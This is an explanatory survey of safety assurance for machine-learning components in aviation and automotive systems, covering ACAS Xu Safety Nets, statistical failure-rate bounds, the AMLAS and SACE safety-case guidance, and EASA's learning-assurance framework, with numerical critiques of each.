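Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, propose avoiding the proof where the correct answers are already known. In a Safety Net, a network reproduces most of a table of correct outputs. The developers run the network at every point in the table and, wherever it is wrong, store the correct output in a second, smaller table. In operation, the system checks the smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry there.

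The method was tested on simplified open-source versions of the collision-avoidance logic. The horizontal system has 40 networks, each with three inputs: a distance and two angles. With 32 distances and 41 values for each angle, each network has to reproduce 53,792 grid points. The vertical system has nine networks with about four million points each. The networks matched the original table at 99.65 per cent of the horizontal points and 97.77 per cent of the vertical ones. When the remaining errors, roughly 7,500 and 810,000 points, are stored, the system gives the same advisory as the table at every grid point.

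This meets the demand for validation over the whole input space more completely than any other method described so far, provided the input space is the grid. Developers can train and test on the same data without losing rigour, because the network only has to compress a known table and need not generalise. Even a poor network is acceptable, since it only makes the second table larger.

Real aircraft do not stay on grid points, so this version of the system moves each actual situation to the nearest point and uses the advisory stored for it. If the 41 angles are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and the system may treat an intruder as up to 4.5 degrees away from its true bearing. At the maximum range of 56,000 feet, that is a sideways error of about 4,400 feet. The original systems interpolate between points instead. Christensen and colleagues also describe an earlier Safety Net, by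 Damour and colleagues, which divided a reduced version of the problem into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check the network throughout each box. That approach covers the space between the points but requires more computation.

The guarantee also depends on the original table being correct, because the Safety Net will exactly reproduce any dangerous advisory the table contains. For problems like the motor alarm, where people use a network because nobody knows the right answers, there is no table to start from.

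The complete horizontal and vertical systems occupy 4.76 and 222.83 MiB (one MiB is 1,048,576 bytes), which is more than a plain list of advisories would need. With one byte for the advisory at each grid point, the list would take only 2.05 and 34.8 MiB and give exactly the same outputs. Christensen and colleagues compare their systems with the full ACAS X logic, which takes at least 4 GiB but covers far more situations. More compact storage could reduce the vertical Safety Net to an estimated 20 MiB, but the nine possible advisories also fit into half a byte, which would reduce the vertical list to 17.4 MiB. Compression may save memory for the real ACAS Xu, which would have about 1.2 billion points for each network. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that a Safety Net on that scale would be considerably larger than theirs, and nobody has yet shown how large.

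### Certifying a failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage statistical procedure for regulators. First, an authority sets an acceptable failure probability δ and defines the range of disturbances ε that the system must tolerate, such as glare or sensor noise. The developers then estimate the failure probability by sampling, and the system passes if an upper bound on that probability is no greater than δ. This procedure supplies the pass mark that the York list lacked and makes the choice of an acceptable risk a public decision for the authority.

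The sampling methods, RoMA and gRoMA, need no access to the network's weights. For a classifier, they work as follows:

1. Choose an input that the network classifies correctly, and generate many random disturbances of it within ε.
2. For each one, record the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer.
3. Test whether these values follow a normal distribution, and transform them mathematically if they do not.
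4. Calculate from the fitted distribution how often the value would exceed a set threshold.
5. Repeat this for other inputs, average the results and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

The fourth step lets the method estimate the probability of failures that never occurred in the sample. Levy and Perl report that its estimates for ACAS Xu networks were within 1 per cent of an exact count and took minutes rather than hours. They also argue that formal verification is impractical for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. That limit seems too low for verifying small changes around a single image, since the classifiers in the 2026 competition probably have far more neurons.

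Accuracy to within 1 per cent is much too coarse for the main example, an automatic emergency braking system with a target of δ = 10^−9 per hour. In a test on text, the method estimated a robustness of 94.44 per cent when the true value was 94.61 per cent. The estimate was close, but its error was more than a million times the target.

For a normal distribution, a probability of 10^−9 corresponds to a value six standard deviations above the mean, where a sample of ordinary size contains nothing. Suppose one disturbance in 100,000 triggers a different kind of failure, while all the others produce normally distributed values. A sample of 1,000 misses this failure 99 per cent of the time and passes the normality test, so the method may report 10^−9 when the true rate is 10,000 times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow weakness and so certify an unsafe system. If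 the values fail the normality test, they suggest narrowing ε until the values pass and declaring the rest of the original range uncertified.

Hoeffding's inequality does not help at this level either. Levy and Perl note that developers can use it to calculate in advance how many samples they need for δ = 10^−9 with 99 per cent confidence, but they do not give the number. For a margin of 10^−9, it is about 2.3 × 10^18 images, which would take about 73,000 years to test at a million per second. Even the no-failure rule would require 4.6 billion independent tests at that confidence. The braking example describes the procedure but reports no measurements, so it provides no evidence that a real system could pass.

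The method has two further gaps. It estimates a failure probability per disturbed image, while the target is a rate per hour, and a camera that takes 30 images per second produces 108,000 in an hour. If every missed image counted as a failure, the failure probability allowed per image would have to be about 10^−14. The method also disturbs only images that the network already classifies correctly, so a network that misses one pedestrian in a hundred in perfect conditions could get the same score as one that misses none.

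## Safety cases for machine learning: AMLAS, 2021–2025

A test result or a proof establishes one property of a network. Before an authority can rely on it, someone has to explain which hazard the property controls and why the test conditions resemble real use. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for building this explanation while developers build the network. The method is meant mainly for supervised learning that ends before the system enters service.

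AMLAS has six stages, and each ends with a pattern for part of a safety case. The pattern is a diagram in goal structuring notation, with blanks for the details of the product. Developers fill in the blanks, and the completed diagrams form the safety case for the machine learning component.

| Stage | Input | Activity | Evidence | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | Decide which safety requirements the component must meet | The allocated requirements and the descriptions behind them | The component satisfies its allocated requirements in the defined environment |
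| 2. Safety requirements | The allocated requirements | Turn them into measurable requirements on the model, and check these by expert review or simulation | Results of the check | The model's requirements preserve the intent of the allocated ones, and the model satisfies them |
| 3. Data | The model's requirements | Specify, collect and check three separate data sets | Justification of the data requirements, log of how the team produced the data, results of the checks | The data are sufficient |
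| 4. Model learning | The model's requirements, development data and internal test data | Train candidate models, test them and select one | Development log and internal test results | The development of the model is sufficient |
| 5. Verification | The model, its requirements and the verification data | Test the model independently, prove properties of it, or both | Verification log and results | The model satisfies each requirement on inputs that its developers did not use |
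| 6. Deployment | The model, the system safety requirements and a set of operating scenarios | Install the model, monitor it and test the whole system | Log of expected errors and integration test results | The component still satisfies its allocated requirements in the real system |

The claim in the first row is the top-level claim of the safety case, and the others support it. The arguments about data and learning join the main argument at "assurance claim points", which mark places where a reader needs more reason for confidence. Records of good development therefore support the test evidence but cannot replace it.

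*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, a journal article by Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), describes the same six stages as the 2021 guidance, with a revised deployment stage and a new example about stop signs. The 2021 guidance uses several examples, including a self-driving car that has to detect pedestrians at a crossing.

### Where the hazards come from

AMLAS starts from safety requirements for the whole system and does not explain how to find them. Its first diagram includes an explicit assumption that the system's safety process has identified them correctly. If that process missed a hazard, developers could complete all six stages without error and still produce an unsafe system.

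York's separate guidance for this earlier work first appeared in 2022. In the latest version, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) ask the team to define the conditions in which the system will operate and list the scenarios it may meet there. The team then breaks each scenario into steps and finds the points where the system makes a decision.

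For every decision, the team compares the real situation with the machine's estimate of it and works out the result of each option. For example, if a robot has not detected an object in its path and keeps going, they collide. If it detects the object but only slows down, they still collide, though less hard. Stopping avoids the collision but may leave the robot blocking the way.

A hazardous scenario combines what the machine is doing, the state of its surroundings and its decision. In the crossing example, one such scenario is that the car is approaching, a pedestrian is on the crossing, and the car keeps its speed. The scenario does not include what the car detected, because that is only a possible cause. The car may have failed to detect the pedestrian, or it may have detected the pedestrian and made the wrong decision.

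The team next writes safety requirements for the behaviour of the whole car, such as stopping before an occupied crossing. Engineers divide these among the sensing, control and actuation systems, and then among smaller parts. When they assign a requirement to a component that uses machine learning, the team can continue with AMLAS.

SACE leaves others to decide what "sufficiently safe" means, although every later number in the safety case depends on that decision. It cites a UK Law Commission consultation that asked the public to choose between three standards for self-driving cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause accidents through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. None won a majority.

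### From the crossing to a number

In the AMLAS example, the object detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away. This requirement would be the same for a detector that did not use machine learning.

AMLAS does not derive the 50 metres, and whether that distance is enough depends on the car's speed. If the car takes one second to react and then slows by 5 metres per second every second, it needs about 33 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 57 metres from 70 km/h. The requirement is therefore adequate for this car only if the description of its surroundings limits its speed.

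The second stage translates the requirement into terms that apply to a model. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in an image. AMLAS takes its requirement for these boxes from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi, 2020). No box may be more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. If the smallest box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, the model's box can be at most 44 by 110.

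On its own, this requirement is easy to satisfy, since a model can meet it by never drawing a box or by drawing one around only the pedestrian's shoes. AMLAS adds two performance requirements. The model must locate the pedestrian within 5 pixels of the actual position, and must identify the presence of any person in the defined area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93". It must also work across the expected range of lighting and for any pose.

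The distance that 5 pixels represent on the road depends on the camera. If an image 640 pixels wide covers an angle of 60 degrees, 5 pixels correspond to about 45 centimetres at a distance of 50 metres. If the software halves the image's resolution before passing it to the model, they correspond to 90 centimetres. An engineer who shrinks the image to speed up processing would therefore loosen the safety requirement, even though its wording stays the same.

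The figure of 0.93 is ambiguous too. It may mean that the model must find 93 per cent of the people present, or that 93 per cent of its answers must be correct. Under the second reading, if people are rare in the images, a model could pass without ever reporting anyone. AMLAS warns against relying on a single measure and recommends that developers consider missed detections and false alarms together.

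### Four properties of the data

In the third stage, developers must write requirements for four properties of the data and check the data against them.

**Relevance** is how well the data match the conditions of use. Aerial photographs are of little use for a detector that views the road from a car. For the crossing, AMLAS discusses JAAD, a public collection of labelled road scenes. It shows pedestrians in many poses but only a limited range of crossings, so developers may have to justify using it for their own location.

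**Completeness** means that the data cover the ways conditions can vary. AMLAS illustrates this with 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which give 16,856 combinations. Checking the data against these combinations might reveal, for example, that there are no pictures of a half-hidden 40 mph sign on a rainy early morning. Developers must then either fill the gap or explain why it does not matter.

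One picture of each combination of features would show very little about how well the model performs in those conditions. The six features in the stop-sign example, such as rain, fog and glare, can combine in 1,728 ways. To be 95 per cent confident that the model finds at least 95 per cent of signs in each combination, a team would need 59 independent successes in each, or about 102,000 in all. Some combinations cannot occur, which lowers the total, but it is still far more than completeness alone requires.

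**Accuracy** concerns the labels and measurements. A label for a pedestrian's position must specify which part of the body it refers to, and AMLAS suggests the part nearest the road. In a study of eye disease that AMLAS cites, a model made 30 per cent fewer errors when three specialists resolved their disagreements over the labels than when the developers used a majority vote of the same specialists.

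**Balance** is the distribution of examples. Equal numbers from each class may not be enough, because another important feature can still be unbalanced. AMLAS gives the example of a DeepMind model for predicting kidney failure, where 93.6 per cent of the training data came from male patients.

### Training and verification

In the fourth stage, developers train many candidate models and record the reasons for their choices. They test the candidates on internal test data, and if none satisfies the requirements, they go back to the data or the requirements. If several do, they have to choose between different kinds of error, since one model may miss fewer pedestrians while another causes less unnecessary braking.

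The internal test data becomes less useful with repeated testing, for the reason that applied to the 20 networks in the previous section. AMLAS therefore requires a third data set, which the developers never see. A separate team collects this verification data and looks for realistic ways to make the model fail. This team should be more independent of the developers when the model is more critical.

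AMLAS reports no test results for the pedestrian model, but the bound in the previous section gives the score it would need. Suppose the requirement is to find 93 per cent of the people present, and the team tests the model on 1,000 independent examples. At 95 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 3.9 percentage points, so the model would have to succeed on at least 969 of them.

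Verification data do not suit this calculation, because they are chosen to include a larger share of difficult cases than ordinary traffic does. A model that passes verification probably does better in ordinary traffic, but the result is not an estimate of its failure rate there. A team that needs such an estimate should also test the model on a representative sample.

AMLAS allows formal proof as well as testing, but requires developers to justify how they translated the safety requirement into the property they prove. A proof that one image keeps its label when every pixel changes by less than 0.06 is little evidence that the model will work in rain. Paterson and colleagues suggest a tool called DeepCert, which measures a disturbance such as fog on a single scale and finds the level at which the model starts to fail. In their illustrative graph, the stop-sign detector no longer meets its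 requirement at a level of 0.5. That would be useful evidence if someone could show that the fog on the car's roads stays below 0.5.

At this stage, AMLAS leaves others to develop the claims that the test equipment represents the real equipment well enough and that the mathematical model in a proof represents the trained network and its surroundings. The rounding problems of verifiers fall under the second claim.

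### Putting the model in the car

The last stage is meant to keep the system safe when the model is wrong or its assumptions fail. If the developers assumed daylight, the car must measure the light and hand control to the driver when it becomes too dark. If a parked van briefly hides a pedestrian whom the car has already detected, the software can assume the pedestrian is still there.

AMLAS also describes a pedestrian model with a requirement of 80 per cent accuracy, but does not reconcile this figure with the earlier 0.93. The model cannot meet the requirement in every frame, so the system examines several consecutive frames and accepts the majority result. If each frame were right 80 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, the majority of five frames would be right 94 per cent of the time.

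But consecutive frames show the same person looking much the same. If the model always misses the same 20 per cent of pedestrians and always finds the others, it is still right in 80 per cent of the frames that show a pedestrian, but the majority vote corrects none of its misses. An assessor would need to know how often the model misses the same person in several consecutive frames, which per-frame accuracy does not measure.

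The 2025 article makes this stage more thorough by having developers list their assumptions about the hardware, software and surroundings, check the real equipment against the list and repeat the verification tests on that equipment. In the stop-sign example, the car's small computer needs a version of the software that stores the weights less precisely, so the installed model differs slightly from the one that passed verification. Paterson and colleagues also want monitoring of the model's performance, and of wider changes that could make the original requirements unsuitable, to continue for the system's whole life.

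### What happened when people used it

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. Borg and his colleagues, who work in Swedish research and industry, believe this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people who had not written it. They published the software with the complete safety case.

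The safety case was large, with 34 documents and other items, even though the team had kept the operating conditions to a minimum. The team drew three main lessons. First, the simulator especially limited the value of the negative examples, presumably because it contains only the objects programmed into it, while a real street has many other things that might look like a person. Second, the measures for object detectors were hard for people to interpret without training. Third, the formula for choosing the best model contained essential decisions about which errors matter most, so the whole team had to agree on it.

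Borg and colleagues conclude that their evidence is sufficient for the machine learning in SMIRK. This is their own judgement and applies to the simulator, but their work is evidence that an outside team can complete the AMLAS process.

Paterson and colleagues summarise other applications of AMLAS that met difficulties before and after training. A team led by Festor used AMLAS for the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. The team found it hard to define the scope and the safety requirements because the illness and the hospital setting are uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the model could lead to them.

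In a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, one hazard emerged only after deployment. The model could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team had to revise its hazard analysis. Hawkins and others also produced a full safety argument for a satellite system that detects wildfires. The argument focused on the hazards of missing a fire and reporting a false one. According to a company quoted on the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page, the satellite mission was simulated.

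Interest in AMLAS has continued in defence. In a talk titled *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*, Murali (2026), a safety engineer at Thales, described aligning the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS and making that assurance stricter as human supervision decreases.

Paterson and colleagues treat these studies as some evidence that people can apply AMLAS in different industries. They are still evaluating how well it produces clear safety cases, and acknowledge that defining precise measures for the safety requirements and justifying the data requirements on safety grounds remain open problems.

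### Can a good argument hide weak evidence?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to safety cases in general in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She wrote that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. She thought engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe, and noted that there was little research on whether safety cases work.

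The most serious example is the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 concluded that a careful one would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" after decades of flying, and had treated the task as paperwork.

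AMLAS could make this problem worse, because its patterns provide the structure of a good argument in advance. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy offers a prototype tool that creates the safety case automatically as developers add their documents. The resulting safety case can look complete even if the documents are weak.

The illustrative stop-sign example in the 2025 article shows how this might happen. The detector must find stop signs within 80 metres in 95 per cent of frames. The developers translate this and two other requirements into a single score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. For one type of sign, this score averages precision (the share of detections that are correct) over all levels of recall (the share of real signs found). A detector that makes no false detections but misses 10 per cent of the signs scores 0.90 and passes, although the safety requirement allows it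 to miss only 5 per cent.

The data in the example raise similar doubts. The car is for British roads but the pictures come from Germany, and the proposed remedy is to remove signs that Britain does not use. The remaining pictures still show traffic driving on the right and most signs on the opposite side of the road from where they would be in Britain. Another requirement calls for equal numbers of each sign. The developers balance the classes by combining rare wildlife warnings into one, which means the model can no longer tell those signs apart.

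Paterson and colleagues require a justification for the 0.90 threshold, and a careful assessor would probably notice the gap. But the diagram does not show which justifications are weak. Willers and colleagues, whom Borg and colleagues cite, argued in 2020 that there was still no settled way to decide whether a safety case covers a particular concern well enough.

One reply is to put the objections into the safety case itself, as Bloomfield and colleagues at Adelard, a British safety consultancy, did in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). Besides templates for requirements, hazard analysis and safety monitors, they provided general templates for "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. Developers must answer each defeater or show it as unresolved.

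The majority vote at the crossing would be a good place for a defeater. The claim is that several frames compensate for errors in a single frame, and the defeater is that the errors may have the same cause. To answer it, the developers could count the pedestrians in the test videos that the model misses in most frames of a series. If there are many, the claim fails even if the average accuracy is high.

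Paterson and colleagues criticise the Adelard templates for not explaining how to connect the safety case to machine learning development activities. AMLAS is strongest in this area, so the two approaches complement each other. Under AMLAS, the verification team already has to try to break the model, and using defeaters would mean challenging the safety argument in the same way.

But defeaters cover only the doubts that someone has thought of, and developers who believe in their product may think of doubts that are easy to answer. The case therefore also needs independent reviewers. SACE suggests that an independent, suitably qualified person should review the hazardous scenarios and the reasoning behind them. For a machine learning component, the reviewers would also need the data and the model, because they could not count the missed pedestrians from the diagram and a summary of the results.

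Leveson's objection is a strong reason not to judge a safety case by how convincing it looks, but a weaker reason to abandon safety cases altogether. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep them in a shorter form called "risk cases". The problem with the German pictures is easy to find because the developers had to write down where their data came from and why they thought the pictures were suitable.

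## Learning assurance in aviation, 2020–2026

Developers can choose whether to follow AMLAS, but aircraft manufacturers have less freedom because the authority that approves their designs expects the evidence that aviation standards call for. From 2019, regulators and manufacturers tried to agree on what should replace that evidence when part of the software is a trained model.

### Where the existing standards stop

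SAE International, an American engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which develops aviation standards in Europe, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. In April 2021 the committee published a statement of concerns, AIR6988 (ER-022 in Europe). In a later set of slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), it summarised the gap it had found.

Aviation standards have two layers. Engineers develop a complete system, such as a landing aid, under ARP4754, and divide its requirements among pieces of software and hardware. They then develop the software under DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, and the electronic hardware under DO-254. According to the committee, this lower layer relies on knowledge that engineers can write down, software that people design and others can understand and audit, and source code that engineers can trace to functional requirements.

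A trained model does not fit any of this because its behaviour comes from data, and people cannot directly understand its design or trace it to the system's requirements. The steering controller with six weights had the same problem on a small scale.

Engineers can still use ARP4754 to work out what the system must do and how dangerous its failures would be, and DO-178C for the program that multiplies the inputs by the weights. They lack only an accepted way to get from the requirements to the weights and to show that the weights are good enough.

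The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft designs in Europe, proposed to fill this gap with learning assurance, its term for assurance of the data, the training and the trained model. In a 2021 paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), the agency argued that assurance should shift to checking whether the data are correct, complete and representative, and to the learning process and its verification. It saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a model trained on samples will perform adequately on new operational data.

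### The W-shaped process

EASA developed much of this idea with Daedalean, a Swiss company building autonomous flight control software. They worked together from July 2019 to March 2020 and again from July 2020 to May 2021. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes both projects. Daedalean hoped to sell machine-learned avionics, so it had an interest in a process it could complete. The report carries a disclaimer that nothing in it should create an expectation of future approval.

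Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to design and code, and up the right side through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA and Daedalean turned the V into a W by adding a downward and an upward stroke in the middle for data and training.

To illustrate the steps, suppose a trained model must find other aircraft in images from a camera on a small aircraft. The pilot needs 25 seconds' warning. If two aircraft fly head-on at 50 metres per second each, they approach each other at 100 metres per second, so the model must find the other aircraft when it is 2.5 kilometres away. At that distance, a 10-metre wingspan covers about 0.23 degrees. In an image that is 4,000 pixels wide and covers 80 degrees, the aircraft is about 11 pixels wide.

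1. **Requirements management.** Engineers follow the usual system process and assign requirements to the model. Here, it must find an aircraft that is 11 pixels wide.
2. **Data management.** The developers collect, label and process separate data sets for training, for choosing among models and for the final test. They need many pictures of aircraft about 11 pixels wide, against cloud, fields and low sun.
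3. **Learning process management.** Before training, they choose the measures of performance, the types of model to try, the method of selecting one, and the hardware and software for training. If they simply counted the aircraft found, success with large, nearby aircraft could hide failures with distant ones.
4. **Model training.** They train models and compare them on the data reserved for this, until they have the best one.
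5. **Learning process verification.** They evaluate the chosen model on the test data, estimate how well it generalises and study its failures. These failures then go into the safety assessment.
6. **Model implementation.** They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the one they used for training.
7. **Inference model verification and integration.** They check the installed model's speed, memory use and accuracy. If it takes two seconds to process an image instead of 0.2, the other aircraft is 180 metres closer when the warning sounds.
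8. **Independent data and learning verification.** They check that the team used the data correctly throughout and that the data meet the requirements, including completeness and representativeness.
9. **Requirements verification.** Engineers return to the usual system process and check the model's requirements, then the whole system's.

Cima and colleagues corrected a phrase from the first project that could have led readers to think developers use the test data while still choosing a model. They allow developers to evaluate several models on the test data only under careful control, because otherwise the guarantees of generalisation no longer hold. Training 20 networks and reporting only the one that passes creates the same problem.

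More can also go wrong in the W than in a conventional V after the developers have a good model. Suppose the trained weights lie between −2 and 2, and the aircraft's computer stores each of them in 8 bits. That allows 256 values about 0.016 apart, so rounding changes a weight by up to 0.008. In a unit with 1,000 inputs that all equal 1, the errors could add up to almost 8. If the errors are random and independent, they mostly cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The smaller figure is much more likely, but the developers cannot assume it, so they have to repeat the accuracy tests on the real equipment.

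The second project focused on this transition, explainability, and the safety assessment. Cima and colleagues considered it essential to check during operation that the inputs still resemble those the developers planned for, because a guarantee about unseen data covers only data of the same kind. They also examined how to combine the model with conventional tracking, which follows an object from one image to the next.

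By 2021 the partners had investigated every step of the W and worked out what each involves. They also reported that others had tried the process on further aviation applications. This work does not show how much evidence an authority would accept at each step.

### EASA's AI levels

EASA turned this work into a series of concept papers. It opened the first version for comment in April 2021, published Issue 02 in March 2024 and released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026. These papers set out non-binding objectives that EASA expects to turn into rules later. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay, describes the opening chapters of the 2026 version.

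EASA sorts applications into levels according to how people and the AI divide the work. The examples below extend the invented traffic detector.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI gathers and analyses information, without contact with the user or a link to a decision | The system records other aircraft for later study |
| 1A | The AI improves what a person perceives | It marks other aircraft on the pilot's display |
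| 1B | The AI helps a person to decide | It suggests a turn |
| 2A | The AI acts to help a person reach their goal, and the person can override it | It starts the turn, which the pilot can stop |
| 2B | The person and the AI pursue a shared goal and communicate about it, and the person can override the AI | The pilot and the system work out together how to pass several aircraft, and divide the tasks |
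| 3A | The AI has full authority, and a person can step in when it alerts them | A drone avoids traffic and alerts a remote pilot if it has trouble |
| 3B | The AI has full authority and no person is involved | The drone has no pilot to alert |

A system at a low level can still cause harm. At Level 1A the pilot makes every decision, but a pilot who relies on the display may stop looking out of the window. If the system then misses an aircraft, perhaps nobody will see it. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) likewise wrote that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

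### The operational design domain

EASA asks developers to define an operational domain, which describes where and when the whole system will work, and an operational design domain, which describes in more detail the conditions the model must handle. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA treats the two as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who cannot trace an output to a rule can at least show that the model produced it under conditions for which the developers had evidence.

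The step from one domain to the other takes some work. Suppose the traffic detector's operational domain is daytime flight with a visibility of at least 5 kilometres. Mist reduces the contrast between an aircraft and the sky, and by a standard formula the fraction that remains is

exp(−3.9*d*/*V*),

where *d* is the distance to the aircraft and *V* is the visibility. At 2.5 kilometres, an aircraft keeps about 61 per cent of its contrast when the visibility is 20 kilometres, but only 14 per cent when it is 5 kilometres. The operational design domain must therefore include aircraft with 14 per cent of their normal contrast. If the developers took all their pictures on clear days, the system would be within its declared conditions on a misty day, but the model would receive images unlike any in its training data.

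A model can still fail inside its stated domain. A scratched lens or an unusual paint scheme could cause the traffic detector to make errors even in perfect weather and at a distance the developers had planned for. Nobody can list every such image feature in advance. A runtime monitor that checks only distance and visibility will miss these cases, but one that analyzes the images themselves may catch some of them.

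Developers also have little help in writing the definition. EASA makes these definitions central to learning assurance but gives no further guidance on them, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a method. Without such guidance, two companies could define the domain for the same detector quite differently, and the one that left out mist would have an easier test to pass.

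### Data, learning and explanations

EASA's assurance objectives largely follow the W-shaped process. The agency wants evidence about how developers collected, selected and labelled the data, and whether the data are representative. It also wants evidence of the model's performance, generalisation and robustness, which means that small disturbances to the input do not cause large errors. Developers must control versions, link the evidence to the aircraft's safety assessment, and monitor performance after the system enters service.

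It is less clear how developers can meet some of these objectives. EASA describes generalisation, data completeness and robustness as central to making AI assurance practicable, and sponsored a research project, MLEAP, on practical methods for measuring them. Theoretical bounds on generalisation are usually too loose for large networks, so developers mostly depend on tests with held-out data.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability. Operational explainability gives the user the right information at the right moment. A pilot might need to know where the other aircraft is and how certain the detection is, but has no time to study the model. Development explainability is for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who need much more detail. For the traffic detector, they might want the original image, the version of the model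 and a map of the pixels that most affected the detector's output.

Such a map can expose a serious fault. For example, it may show that the model reported an aircraft because of a reflection on the windscreen rather than the aircraft itself. But a sensible map for one image is weak evidence of how the model will handle the next. Explanations are therefore most useful for finding errors, and developers still need tests to estimate how often errors occur.

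### How the demands grow with criticality

The depth of the assurance work depends on the AI level and the damage a failure could do. For aircraft, EASA uses the development assurance level (DAL), aviation's version of the integrity level. Air traffic management has a similar scale for software. Issue 02 includes a separate part on proportionality, with a method for adjusting the objectives.

Every application needs a full initial assessment, which includes its safety, security and ethical risks. The required depth varies for AI assurance, design for human users, and measures against the risks that remain when people supervise the system very little. For example, EASA would expect more evidence for a system that turns the aircraft than for one that recommends a cheaper cruising altitude.

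The same principle applies to AI tools that organisations use in their work. Suppose an engineer uses an AI tool to draft tests for an aircraft's software. If another engineer fully and independently checks the output, the tool may not need to be qualified, or formally shown to be fit for its purpose. If people rely on the output without such a check, EASA wants developers to qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

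EASA also wants to give systems credit for improving safety. Aviation safety assessments traditionally examine what happens when a system fails and do not count the accidents it prevents. Suppose that pilots without a traffic detector fail to see the other aircraft in time in 40 of 100 dangerous encounters. With the detector, they fail in eight, including one in which they would have looked out of the window and seen the aircraft in time if they had not relied on the detector. A traditional assessment concentrates on that one encounter, while an assessment of the net benefit also counts the 33 that the detector made better.

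*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes a proposal under which a demonstrated net benefit could lower the required assurance level by one step. An EASA board would decide, and the reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures. The reasoning is attractive for systems that replace something worse, but it risks being circular. The estimate that pilots miss only eight encounters depends on the detector working as well as its developers believe, which is what assurance is supposed to establish. Developers could get better evidence from "shadow operations", in which a system runs during real flights but nobody acts on its output.

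### What the 2026 version adds

Issue 02 covered machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. EASA (2026) announced that the proposed new issue adds Level 3 and further techniques, including reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. It also covers large language models, which generate text. It excludes artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do almost any task, because EASA does not think anyone can currently certify it.

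In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, usually in a simulator, and learns to choose those that earn the highest reward. No one labels the right answer for each situation, so the evidence must cover the scenarios in the simulator and the rule for giving rewards. If a drone earns a point for every second without a collision and nothing for completing its journey, it may learn to stay on the ground. The reward has much the same role as the performance function in the 1996 list.

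Symbolic AI draws conclusions from facts and rules that engineers can read. That removes part of the problem, but the conclusions can still surprise the people who wrote the rules, because thirty true-or-false facts give more than a billion combinations. EASA therefore asks whether the knowledge is correct and complete, as it does for training data.

Level 3 makes it harder to decide who supervises the system. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two options. Under remote oversight, a person steps in when the system alerts them. Under delegated oversight, an independent technical system imitates an attentive human supervisor. EASA intends both to satisfy the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI.

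Remote oversight works only if the system can detect its own problems, and a detector that misses an aircraft will not alert anyone to the miss. Delegated oversight resembles the older safety bag, and it could be strong protection if the independent system is simple enough to verify by conventional means. If that system also depends on a trained model, developers have to assure two models instead of one. It is also hard to see how a machine can provide human oversight, unless the people who designed it and set its limits legally count as the overseers.

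Comments on Proposed Issue 03 were due by 12 August 2026. In September, EASA still referred to it as a proposal.

### The rule proposal

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The agency wrote these detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics as the main subjects and reports that the proposal covers systems based on data. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that it applies to Level 1 and 2 systems, which assist people or cooperate with them.

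The proposal leaves the existing rules for each part of aviation unchanged. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, which draws on the regulatory staff of the training company CAE, describes it as a new set of high-level requirements that do not depend on a particular technology. EASA therefore need not rewrite them whenever developers adopt a new type of network. But a requirement for "representative data" does not specify how many misty days the developers of the traffic detector must include. They would have to get that number from a more detailed standard or agree it with EASA.

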